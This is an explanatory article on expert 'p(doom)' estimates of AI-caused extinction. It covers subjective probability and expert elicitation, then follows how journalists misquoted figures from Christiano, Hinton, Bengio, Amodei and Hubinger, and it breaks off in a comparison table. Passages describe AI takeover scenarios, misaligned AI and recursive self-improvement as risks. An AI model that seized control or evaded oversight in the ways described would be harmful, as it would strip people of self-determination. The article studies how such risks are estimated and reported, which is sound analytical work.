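# Expert estimates of the probability of AI extinction: how they are made, quoted and distorted, and how reliable they are

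## What does a probability of AI extinction say?

Many people who build or study artificial intelligence think it could cause human extinction or another disaster from which humanity would never recover. Some of them estimate the probability of this in interviews, podcasts, posts and surveys, and their estimates range from well under 1% to more than 99%. The informal name for such a number is p(doom), where "p" stands for probability. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the dangers of AI, defines it as the subjective probability that AI will cause existentially catastrophic outcomes. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, though people who use the term p(doom) differ on what they count as doom.

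The term "p(doom)" seems to have first appeared on 25 May 2009, when a programmer named Tim Tyler used it in a comment on LessWrong, a forum about human reasoning and the dangers of AI. Tyler, a sceptic, wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom), and suspected attention-seeking and good marketing. His examples, which were unrelated to AI, were the Doomsday Clock and the astronomer Martin Rees, who had mentioned a probability of 0.5 in his book *Our Final Century*. According to Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, the term began as an inside joke among rationalists, the community around forums like LessWrong. It spread beyond them in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and well-known scientists began to warn of the risks. In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explained it to general readers, after researchers at the AI company Anthropic had made headlines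 with their warnings.

### Degrees of belief

A probability of AI extinction is a subjective probability, a number for how strongly a person believes that extinction will happen. Someone who gives 20% means that there is a 20% chance of it happening. She does not mean that doom has followed in 20% of similar cases, as the explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* notes, or that there is a 20% chance that doom is inevitable, although the word "doom" can suggest that. Other probabilities can be calculated from records. In 1662 John Graunt, a London merchant, used parish death records to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could repeat the calculation, as the Cosmos Institute points out in contrasting his figure with p(doom), but nobody has such records for AI and extinction.

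A probability for something that can happen only once is hard to interpret if probability means frequency. Philosophers call this the problem of the single case. A coin tossed exactly once comes up heads either 0% or 100% of the time, whatever its bias. Many events cannot be repeated, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the 2020 American presidential election as an example. People still find it natural to give a candidate a 60% chance of winning.

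Subjective probability avoids the problem because the number describes what a person knows and believes, and a person can be unsure about a single event. The statistician David Spiegelhalter describes a demonstration of this in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*. He asks someone for the probability that a coin will land heads, and they say "50–50". He flips it, looks at it without showing them, and asks what *their* probability is now. Most people hesitate, then grudgingly repeat "50–50". The coin has already landed, so no randomness is left and the number measures only their ignorance. Spiegelhalter has seen the coin and would give a different probability, though neither of them has made a mistake.

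The classic definition of how strongly someone believes something, from the Italian actuary Bruno de Finetti, uses bets. Your probability for an event is the price at which you would as readily buy as sell a bet that pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Someone with a 10% belief in AI extinction would therefore price such a bet at ten cents. Since nobody could collect the dollar after extinction, the definition is usually changed to ask only which price the person regards as fair, whether or not she ever bets.

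The betting definition also shows why such probabilities must be consistent with each other. Suppose someone gives 10% to "AI takes over and humanity dies out" but only 5% to "AI takes over". The first can't be more likely than the second, because it includes it. If each bet pays $1, an opponent can sell her the first for ten cents, buy the second from her for five, and keep at least five cents whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and a person whose probabilities obey the laws of probability can't be made to lose this way.

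Consistency is a weak test, though, because a set of numbers can be perfectly consistent and still absurd. Spiegelhalter's example is a man who is 99.9% certain that he can fly off his roof. Checking subjective probabilities against events connects them to the world. No instrument measures the "true" chance of rain on a given day, but one can collect all the days on which a forecaster gave 70% and see whether it rained on about 70% of them. This match is called calibration. Forecasts of human extinction can't be checked this way, because there are no past cases and nobody would be left to do the checking if it happened.

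De Finetti opened his treatise with the words "probability does not exist". Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “Probability Does Not Exist”*, argues that he was denying only that probability is an objective property of the world. On this reading, his claim does not rule out p(doom) as a degree of belief.

People often express uncertainty in words instead, but the same phrase can cover a wide range of probabilities. Before the CIA-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs failed in 1961, American military planners had given it a 30% chance of success. Spiegelhalter recounts that by the time their assessment reached President Kennedy, the 30% had become "a fair chance".

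### Informal estimates and expert elicitation

Most of the well-known figures for AI extinction are informal estimates given in interviews or researchers' posts, usually with no agreed definition of the event and no full record of the reasoning. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that no standard method exists for calculating p(doom). Each person weighs how soon powerful AI will arrive, how hard it will be to make it pursue the goals its makers intend, and how well governments will cope. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and a Nobel laureate, has put the probability at 10–20%, but he told CNN that people who estimate such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling", as Axios reported.

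Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for getting probabilities from experts. Morgan's *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* describes it as seeking "carefully reasoned judgments from experts about an uncertain quantity or process" in their own field, often as a full probability distribution. Regulators use it when data are scarce and a decision cannot wait. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) sets out rules for putting numbers on expert uncertainty. It recommends basic training in probability judgements for everyone who makes an assessment, and it requires questions defined well enough that someone could, at least in principle, determine the true answer.

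A forecasting question should have an answer that people would agree on once the outcome is known, which is harder to achieve than it looks. "Will any human being be alive on 1 January 2100?" meets this standard, but "Will AI go badly?" does not, because two people could live through the same future and disagree about the answer.

Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, warns against treating expert elicitation as a cheap alternative to doing the science. The related paper *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* distinguishes topics on which some people know enough to make informed predictions from topics on which nobody does. Elicitation can clarify a question and record the reasoning behind the answers. Whether anyone knows enough to make informed predictions about AI extinction is disputed. If nobody does, even a good elicitation procedure cannot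 produce them.

### Five things to know about a number

To interpret a percentage, a reader needs to know what event it refers to, what period it covers, what condition it assumes, whether the person giving it has allowed for other people's opinions, and what form the answer took.

The event that a probability refers to causes the most confusion. *Disambiguating Doom* lists several that could count as doom, among them the death of billions of people, human extinction, and the loss of a large part of the future's value. Some of these can happen without the others. A war with AI-designed weapons might kill billions and leave survivors who rebuild. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people could permanently lose any real say in their future through gradual institutional change, without such a catastrophe. Doom can also mean AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting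 control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not people die. Extinction could happen without takeover, since people might use AI to design a pathogen that kills everyone.

A comment under *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a 2024 post by Isaac King, gives an example of two people who don't say which event their p(doom) refers to. Alice and Bob both think it very likely that humanity will lose control of its future to AI, and neither is especially worried that AI will kill everyone. Alice puts her p(doom) at 90%, meaning loss of control, while Bob puts his at 5%, meaning extinction. Alice concludes that Bob thinks humanity will stay in charge, when in fact he gives loss of control 95% and accepts it as a consequence of building AI. Their real disagreement is about whether building AI is worth losing control, which nobody could tell from the two percentages.

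The time horizon is the period that an estimate covers. King's list of possible meanings includes death by AI within 5–10 years and death by AI within 80–200 years, and he adds that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means at any point in the future. People who agree about everything else can give very different estimates if they use different horizons. For example, an invented constant risk of 1% a year adds up to a little under 10% over ten years and about 53% over 75 years, and it approaches certainty over an unlimited future.

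A conditional probability is the probability of an event assuming that something else happens first. In this debate the usual assumption is that someone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Someone who doubts this will happen soon can give a very high conditional estimate and a very low overall one. Other conditions concern what people do about the danger. One reader of the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Stop talking about p(doom)* objected that p(doom) sounds like a constant of nature, when it might be much lower under effective global regulation than if nobody acts.

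Even one word can introduce a condition. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 5% for human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the organisers of an event at Harvard asked their audience an adapted version of the question, with the word "unimpeded" added in brackets. Before the event, the median answer fell in the 40–60% band. Nobody can tell how much of the gap is due to the wording, because the audience had also chosen to come, ticked bands instead of typing numbers as the researchers had, and answered more than two years later.

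One person can also honestly give two different probabilities for the same question. *Independent impressions* (Aird, 2021) defines an independent impression as roughly what you would believe if you ignored the fact that other people disagree with you. You may still use their reasons. An all-things-considered estimate also gives some weight to the disagreement itself. A researcher whose own reasoning leads her to 50%, but who knows that many colleagues she respects are nearer 5%, might settle on 20%. She could report either 50% or 20% without misleading anyone, provided she explains which it is. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Independent impression* traces the idea to a blog comment by Rolf Nelson, who complained that there was no accepted term for the opinion each person held before factoring in everyone else's. The distinction matters to anyone who gathers estimates, because ten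 people who have already adjusted their estimates towards one another's provide less evidence than ten who reached the same figure separately.

Finally, the answer may be a point (15%), a range (10–30%) or a bound (more than 10%). A bound is the least informative, because "more than 10%" fits a belief of 11% and a belief of 95%, but it may be all the speaker needs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, once put the odds of badly made AI wiping out humanity at "easily larger than 10%", and added that if they were under 1% he would turn to other dangers instead. He didn't need a more exact figure to make that decision. A range is harder to interpret, because it may mean that the person's belief is itself imprecise or that her answer depends on what the questioner means by doom. Either way, she has not given the midpoint as her estimate.

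### One forecaster, three percentages

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that someone builds superintelligence within ten years, a 40% chance of an AI takeover if that happens, and a 50% chance of human extinction if there is a takeover. She can truthfully give her p(doom) as 40%, the chance of a takeover if superintelligence is built in that time; 20%, the chance that it is built in that time and a takeover follows; or 10%, the chance that all three happen.

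| Question | Calculation | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| If someone builds superintelligence within ten years, will AI take over? | 0.4 | 40% |
| Will someone build superintelligence within ten years, and will AI then take over? | 0.5 × 0.4 | 20% |
| Will both of these happen, and will humanity die out as a result? | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 10% |

She can multiply the numbers because each is the probability of a step given that the earlier steps have happened. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that the steps don't have to be independent. But it would be a mistake to multiply three probabilities that a person had estimated separately, each without regard to the others.

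The 20% could also be a conditional probability. If someone asks her how likely it is that takeover and extinction both happen *once superintelligence exists*, she multiplies 0.4 by 0.5 and again gets 20%. Two newspapers could therefore both correctly quote her as saying 20%, one meaning the unconditional chance of takeover and the other the chance of extinction once superintelligence exists.

The 10% also leaves out extinction caused by superintelligence built after the ten-year period, or by people using weaker AI. Her probability of extinction from AI by any route and at any date is therefore at least 10%, and could be much higher. The ten years apply only to building superintelligence. She has not given a date for the takeover or the extinction, so a headline announcing a 10% chance of extinction "within a decade" would misreport her estimate.

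Her estimates can also change when her opinion of the danger doesn't. If a company built superintelligence tomorrow, her probability of takeover would rise from 20% to 40% and her probability of extinction from 10% to 20%, although she would think the technology just as dangerous as before.

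## What did Christiano, Hinton, Bengio and Amodei say, and how were they quoted?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has published a real set of estimates much like that imaginary forecaster's. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers. He led the team at OpenAI that tried to make language models do what people intend, and now runs a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. In April 2023 he gave two percentages on a podcast and eight more in a post. By early May, several headlines had reduced them to a 50% chance of doom.

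### Christiano's two numbers on Bankless

*How to Solve AI Alignment with Paul Christiano* (22 April 2023) is a two-hour interview on Bankless, a podcast that mostly covers cryptocurrency. The chapter titled "Percentage Likelihood of Death by AI" lasts about two minutes. The hosts, David Hoffman and Ryan Sean Adams, had earlier interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought it was almost certainly too late to make AI safe. They asked Christiano how likely a "full-out Eliezer Yudkowsky doom scenario" was.

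Business Insider's *Ex-OpenAI researcher says there's a 50% chance AI development could end in* (2023) quotes his answer most fully. Christiano first said there was maybe "a 10-20% chance of AI takeover, [with] many [or] most humans dead". He then said that, unlike Yudkowsky, who expects an extremely fast transformation once someone builds advanced AI, he imagined a transition of about a year, with change speeding up throughout. On that view, he said, many troubles could look like AI problems because they would come "very shortly after you build AI". So his second, overall estimate was maybe a "50/50 chance of doom shortly after you have AI systems" at human level.

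The two numbers describe different events. The first is the probability of an AI takeover that kills a large part of humanity. The second seems to cover anything that ruins humanity's future soon after human-level AI arrives, including disasters in which AI never takes control.

Hoffman, who had been in the conversation, announced the episode to subscribers in *Why you need to listen to our conversation with Paul Christiano*. He treated the first number as the answer, giving a 10–20% chance of misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) leading to "a catastrophic outcome for the human race", and didn't mention the 50%.

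### The post that separated the numbers

On 27 April, five days after the episode, Christiano published a post on LessWrong called "My views on 'doom'". He said in a comment that he wrote it largely because people had misinterpreted some numbers he gave on a podcast. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, another LessWrong post, turns his estimates into diagrams and reproduces the full list.

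| Outcome | Parts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | AI that humans build takes over: 15%. It doesn't, but it builds smarter AI and a takeover follows later: 7% | 22% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | Because of a takeover: 11%. For other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism: 9% | 20% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | Takeover: 22%. Most humans die without a takeover: 9%. Some other way: 15% | 46% |

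By "powerful AI" Christiano meant AI that makes human labour obsolete, so the ten years begin when such AI exists, not in 2023. The 46% is the closest match to the "50/50" from the podcast, and takeover makes up less than half of it. The last 15 percentage points cover futures in which people drive themselves crazy, create a permanent dystopia or make unwise commitments during a period of very fast change, though most people could still be alive in any of these futures.

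Subtracting the 20% from the 46% leaves 26%, so in more than half of the futures Christiano counted as ruined, most people do not die within the ten years. He specified that "most" meant more than half of humanity. He gave no total for extinction. He called the 9% an "extinction probability" in one line of his list, but later admitted that this was imprecise.

All of these figures assume that people will try to prevent the danger. When Christiano was asked what would happen if nobody tried, he put the chance of takeover by AI that humans build at about 50%, up from the 15% in his list, though he added that it isn't clear what "no effort" would mean. Someone who quotes him as saying 50% could therefore mean either the chance of a ruined future or the chance of takeover if nobody tries to stop it, but he never gave 50% as the chance of extinction.

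He also asked readers to treat the percentages as having "0.5 significant figures", since he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Only the 15% estimate had much to do with his job. He did not recommend deferring even to that one, and still less to the others, including the 46%.

### "ChatGPT creator"

The headlines came on 3 May, six days after the post. The Independent published Cuthbertson's *ChatGPT creator says there's 50% chance AI ends in 'doom'* (2023), which leaves out the 10–20% figure. Cuthbertson first reported that Christiano saw a significant chance of AI leading to "the destruction of humanity", then gave the 50/50 figure, and later added a remark by Christiano about "the most likely way we die". A reader would conclude that Christiano gave human extinction a 50% chance, but the figure he had published the week before for the death of most people was 20%.

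The description of Christiano was also misleading. Cuthbertson's first sentence calls him "one of the creators", and the headline omits "one of". Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, before the company released ChatGPT in November 2022. The description is partly true, because OpenAI used the training method he had helped to invent.

Business Insider also put the 50% in its headline, but its article includes both numbers and most of the explanation that connects them. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* drew on that article and changed "doom" to "the doom of humankind". It also reported that Christiano gave a 10–20% chance of a takeover happening "eventually", a word that does not appear in Business Insider's quotations. Later in the article, the writer correctly noted that even Christiano gave only a relatively small chance of most people dying, which contradicted the article's opening.

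Fortune's headline used the other number (Bove, 2023, *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'*) and kept the takeover and the deaths, so it matches what the hosts had asked about. But Bove put the 50-50 sentence first and the 10–20% sentence straight after it, without the explanation that came between them in Business Insider's account, which makes the second number sound like a correction of the first. Business Insider's order is more likely to be the original, since Christiano began the 50/50 sentence with "Overall". Bove also wrote that the calamity could come "in the near future", although Christiano had counted from the arrival of human-level AI and doesn't say in the quotations when he expected that.

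### Christiano's estimates in 2026

Three years later Christiano was much more worried about the short term. On 9 September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was now a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". His first reason was that AI might soon do AI research without human help. Each improvement would then produce more and better automated researchers, which could improve AI further. OpenAI had predicted that it might have AI capable of this within 18 months. Christiano thought it could easily take from several months to several years.

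In November Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, a series of public talks in Toronto organised by Geoffrey Hinton. Wells (2026) quotes the opening at length in *Driverless*. Christiano began with what he called his most important sentence, that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems would "call the shots" on Earth as humans do today, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition or soon after. Even if nobody did, he said, a takeover would end human self-determination.

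The sentence contains no number, and Christiano said it was hard to say what counted as a high risk. He did estimate that if companies developed AI as fast as they could, the chance of takeover within three years would be "something like a coin flip". He hoped governments would slow development, but thought the risk would remain "exceptionally high" even then.

The following week Christiano was a guest on a podcast, and Patel (2026) published the transcript as *Paul Christiano*. The table puts these statements next to his September figures, which Dellinger (2026) reported for Gizmodo in *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely*. Christiano had described those figures as subjective judgements, not the output of a precise model.

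| Occasion | Event | Period | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September statement | Catastrophic loss of human control | 1 year | None | 4% |
| September statement | Catastrophic loss of human control | 3 years | None | 15% |
| November lecture | AI takeover | 3 years | None | "high risk" |
| November lecture | AI takeover | 3 years | Fastest possible development | "something like a coin flip" |
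| November podcast | AI takeover | 1 year | None | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
| November podcast | AI takeover | 1 year | Developers go full speed without precautions | "significantly more than" 10% |
| November podcast | Someone builds superintelligence | 1 year | No slowdown | "maybe a 1/3 chance" |

Christiano had become more alarmed, and told the Toronto audience so, but his "15%" in September and "coin flip" in November don't show how far his opinion had moved. The 15% allows for whatever precautions he expected people to take, while the coin flip assumes the fastest possible development. A reader who saw only the two figures might think that his estimate had more than tripled in two months.

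### How the press quoted him in 2026

The day after the September statement, the news site Semafor ran *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Christiano's statement was about losing control. Semafor quoted him as warning that "most people could die", but he gave no percentage there, and the death of most people is not extinction.

Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, an article for Forbes Australia, quoted the "high risk" sentence from the lecture without attaching a number to it. She called Christiano a former OpenAI researcher, whereas most of the other headlines called him an OpenAI board member. Both descriptions were true, but "board member" makes the warning sound as if it came from inside the company. Christiano told Patel that he was speaking as a private citizen.

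Another sentence from the lecture spread further. Christiano said that for most people in the room, "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident". Gibbs (2026) quoted him correctly in Newsweek, but the headline, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, applied the claim to "you" instead of most of an audience in Toronto. The subtitle of Wells' article went further, attributing to a top AI researcher the claim that AI "will probably kill most of us". That doesn't follow from what Christiano said, because the most likely cause of death only has to be more likely than any other single cause, and its probability can be well under 50%. Heart disease is the leading cause of death in the United States but accounts for only about one death in five.

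The worst error was attributing another person's words to Christiano. Dellinger's article also quoted Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Shlegeris had posted that there was a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year misaligned AI would stop people living normally. He said they might be "dead or enslaved", or suffer collateral damage from events such as wars or the release of bioweapons. Four days later the website Futurism published Wilkins' *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (2026), which cited Gizmodo for Christiano's remarks but also attributed Shlegeris's sentence to Christiano, with the words "Christiano continued".

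Wilkins placed Christiano's remark about the risk remaining "exceptionally high" directly after Shlegeris's 20%, which made the two men's words read like one argument. He also wrote that the odds of *averting* a takeover "over the next year or so" might be no better than a coin toss. Christiano's odds covered a three-year period and assumed the fastest development, which he hoped would not happen. The next day the Ukrainian news site 24 Канал repeated the mistake in *Член ради директорів OpenAI каже, що вже за рік ми можемо опинитися* (2026). Its summary attributes to Christiano a 20% probability of people dying or being enslaved, and leaves out the mention of collateral damage.

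The podcast figure changed less. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quoted Christiano's comparison in full and then reported the higher risk if developers race ahead. Only the headline turned "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" into "about 10%". Christiano was indicating the rough size of the risk, and 6% would fit his words. Even the 4% he gave in September might fit, because although it is fewer percentage points from 1% than from 10%, it is four times 1% and 10% is only 2.5 times 4%.

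A headline can also keep the condition attached to an estimate. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) gives the event and the period, and the full headline gives the condition, "if Labs Fail to Take Proactive Steps". That condition is slightly milder than Christiano's, because he was imagining companies that build AI as quickly and easily as they can. But someone who reads only the headline will still know that the 50% depends on what the companies do.

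### Hinton's 50% and his 10–20%

Geoffrey Hinton has given two very different estimates of the existential risk from AI, depending on how much weight he gives to other people's opinions. In 2024 he told METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, that he actually thought the risk was "more than 50%". He said he didn't usually say so because other people thought it was lower, and that a plausible figure taking account of the opinions of everyone he knew was 10–20%.

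The first number is his independent impression and the second is his all-things-considered estimate. His own reasoning is mostly about intelligence and control. At the Toronto lectures, Field reported, he said that nature offers few examples of less intelligent systems controlling more intelligent ones. He compared humans supervising superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising an extremely tough adult. Someone who finds this convincing could easily end up above 50%, but hesitate because colleagues he respects are not convinced.

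The 10–20% figure became famous, usually without the explanation. Elon Musk has said he probably agrees with it. In December 2024 a BBC radio interviewer asked Hinton whether he had changed his mind about a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, and he answered "Not really, 10% to 20%". When another guest remarked that he was going up, Hinton replied "If anything". The Guardian then reported that he had shortened the odds of AI wiping out humanity over the next 30 years. But he had given METR the same range earlier that year.

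Other versions of Hinton's estimate differ in the event and the time horizon. *The problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, quotes Hinton's "more than 50%" and a figure of 10% within 20 years. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, a report on a later interview, gives his estimate as 20% within 20 years for catastrophic harm to humanity. Most of the variation comes from changes in the question and from the difference between his own view and the view he adjusts for others' opinions, so treating the figures as a trend would exaggerate how much his opinion changed.

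Hinton doesn't claim much precision. In the interview that Digital Watch covered, he cautioned that "these numbers are all just gut feelings", and he told CNN much the same. A rise from 10% to 20% is therefore weak evidence that he has learned something new. Imprecision doesn't explain away the larger gap between his two answers, because he gave a reason for it.

### The inputs behind Bengio's 20%

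Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, is unusual in having given the parts of his estimate. In July 2023 he told the Australian broadcaster ABC that he got a probability of around 20% that AI turns out catastrophic. The ABC reported several inputs:

- a 50% chance that AI reaches human-level abilities within a decade
- a more than 50% chance that AI itself, or people using it, would then turn the technology against humanity on a large scale
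- a chance of maybe 50% that humanity could hold off such attacks

Catastrophe requires the defence to fail, so the third input has to be subtracted from 100%, which also gives 50%. If each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, the calculation is 0.5 × (more than 0.5) × 0.5. The result is 12.5% if the middle number is exactly 50%, and 25% if it is 100%. The middle number must be 80% for the result to be 20%. The ABC did not report him giving that figure, but it is consistent with "more than 50%".

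Quoting the estimate as "Bengio: 20%" leaves out most of this context. The estimate includes attacks by people, so it isn't the probability of an AI takeover. It isn't the probability of extinction either, because a large-scale attack could succeed without killing everyone. It also covers only human-level AI that arrives within ten years, so any risk of catastrophe from AI built later would be additional.

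A reader who knows the inputs can disagree with one of them and keep the rest. Someone who accepts the 80% and the 50% but is 90% sure that human-level AI will arrive within the decade would get 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 36%. She would be no more pessimistic than Bengio about what happens once such AI exists.

### Amodei's 25%

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, estimated the probability of a broader event than the other three did. In an interview on *The Logan Bartlett Show* in autumn 2023, he put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10–25%. His figure covered several dangers: the AI model itself might go wrong, people, organisations or nations might misuse it, it might cause conflict between them, or society might fail to cope.

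In September 2025, at an Axios event in Washington, Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". He was again thinking of more than AI acting on its own, including the misuse of national power and the loss of jobs. His earlier range was 10% to 25%, so the new figure doesn't show a rise from 10%. He may have become more pessimistic, or he may just have given one number instead of a range.

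Neither estimate is a probability of extinction. Amodei's description of a disaster would include a government that used AI to make itself impossible to remove, and might include mass unemployment, though people could recover from that. Yet lists of p(doom) estimates show his 25% next to other people's figures for human extinction. His probability of extinction must be lower than 25% if he assigns any probability to disasters that people survive, but he did not say how much lower.

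## How did the press report one researcher's "more than 10%" in September 2026?

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works for Amodei at Anthropic, wrote in a short, easily quoted public post that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was more than 10%. Hubinger leads alignment science, the research that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. His estimate was much clearer about the disaster and the date than Amodei's 25%. Within two days, newspapers, broadcasters and blogs in several countries had repeated the figure, mostly correctly, though one headline attributed it to the wrong man and gave the wrong date.

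### Two posts and a follow-up

Hubinger was replying to Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who announced on X on 8 September that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that improves itself. He wrote that the developers of AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is over. He gave no probability and was describing other people's beliefs, though he clearly shared their fear.

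Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", and that it wasn't clear the company was heading towards one.

He then wrote a follow-up, which Fox Business quotes in full in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. He thought the risk from present models was low, as Anthropic had said in its latest risk report. He was worried about "superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement", that is, from AI building better AI. Anthropic had already said this was happening faster than it had expected.

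Hubinger's estimate is easier to interpret than most public estimates. He put the probability that all humans will die by about September 2036 at more than 10%, with no stated condition. The word "personally" shows that this is his opinion and not the company's, but it doesn't show whether he had already adjusted the estimate for his colleagues' views.

Coxon's period is much shorter, since the end of the decade was only three or four years away, depending on whether one counts 2030. If a constant yearly risk added up to 10% over ten years, only about 4% would fall before the end of 2030. Hubinger didn't give a probability for 2030, and his could be higher or lower than 4%, because the risk depends on when superintelligence arrives and so is unlikely to be constant.

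### Accurate reports

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) quoted Hubinger's sentence exactly. Nolan's (2026) Fortune article, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, changed only the ">" into words and compared the figure with an older survey of AI researchers. NDTV's *Can AI Kill All Humans Within Next Decade?* said the figure was Hubinger's own estimate, not an official one. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* made the same point and added that subjective probabilities of unprecedented events "are not measurements".

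*Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could 'Kill All Humans' Soon* (2026), an article tagged as AI-assisted from the Alaska radio station 650 KENI, reported the estimate fairly accurately. It kept the "more than", the ten-year period and the follow-up, but it left out "personally" and added "Soon" to the headline.

The press had more trouble with the day of the resignation than with the number. Fox Business dated Coxon's thread to Sunday, and Nolan dated it to Monday. The Associated Press gave Tuesday in Huamani (2026), *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* gave Wednesday, which was correct in Europe because Coxon posted late on Tuesday in the United States.

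### From "next decade" to 2030

Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* began by saying three Anthropic researchers had warned that AI "could destroy humans this decade". The third was Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there and wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen "in the next few years". "This decade" fits Coxon and perhaps Marks, but Hubinger's period was ten years, as the article showed when it quoted his post in full a few lines later.

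The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) used both periods in consecutive sentences, first "within the next decade" and then "within the decade". The first sentence closely follows the BBC's report, part of which appears in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). The second seems to be the newspaper's own paraphrase. The newspaper also wrote that "the broader industry" had no plan to solve alignment. Hubinger had written "we", just after naming Anthropic.

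Coxon's post said "end of the decade", which a blogger at Chat GPT Is Eating the World interpreted as 2030. He put the year in the headline of *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) and explained his interpretation below it. A day later, a Fortune commentary used the year without the explanation (Forlini, 2026, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*). Its headline also presented a belief that Coxon had attributed to AI developers as his own claim.

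The AI news site Auton AI News then combined the two men's statements. In *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, Chen (2026) took the number from Hubinger and the date from Coxon, attributed both to Coxon, and dropped "more than" from the headline. Neither man had said this, and a reader who believed it would think that a researcher had put a 10% chance on extinction within about four years. Chen's opening sentence credits Hubinger with more than 10% within the next decade, but the article misquotes him elsewhere, putting "no plan" in quotation marks where he had written that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan".

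### Smaller changes

Maxwell (2026), writing for the San Francisco site SFist, dropped "more than" from the headline, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*. The opening sentence said the 10% applied "without proper safeguards", a condition that wasn't in Hubinger's estimate. His estimate presumably allows for whatever safeguards he expects people to build. His probability of extinction without them would be higher, so Maxwell's version makes him sound less worried than he is. But Maxwell also embedded both men's posts, so readers could check.

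Axios went further in the same direction, writing in its explainer on how AI could kill everyone that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of this in the next decade, a phrase that would also cover a chance of one in a billion. The Associated Press instead softened Coxon's statement. Huamani wrote that "some working on AI development" believed it could "threaten human life", whereas Coxon had written of "the people building AI" and of killing us all. Huamani didn't mention Hubinger or his number.

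*Shut It Down*, published by the South African site Briefly News, called Hubinger a former Anthropic employee, apparently confusing him with Coxon. Hubinger still worked there, which is a large part of why his post was news.

Many otherwise accurate headlines reported a more than 10% chance that AI "could" kill all humans, including CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Taken literally, this is the probability that AI becomes *able* to kill everyone, which must be at least as high as the probability that it does so. Hubinger had used "could" in one sentence and given the number in the next, and the headlines combined the two. Most readers probably understood what he meant.

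The table compares eleven of these reports. "Kept" means that the detail appears in the text, even if only in a quotation.

| Report | Who is credited | Time span | "More than" | "Personally" | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox Business | Hubinger | Next decade | Kept | Kept | Quoted in full |
| NDTV | Hubinger | Next decade | Kept | Kept and explained | Paraphrased, midway |
| 650 KENI | Hubinger | Next decade; headline "soon" | Kept | Dropped | Third paragraph |
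| The Philadelphia Inquirer | Hubinger | Next decade | Kept | Kept | Missing |
| The Next Web | Hubinger | Next decade | Kept | Kept and explained | Missing |
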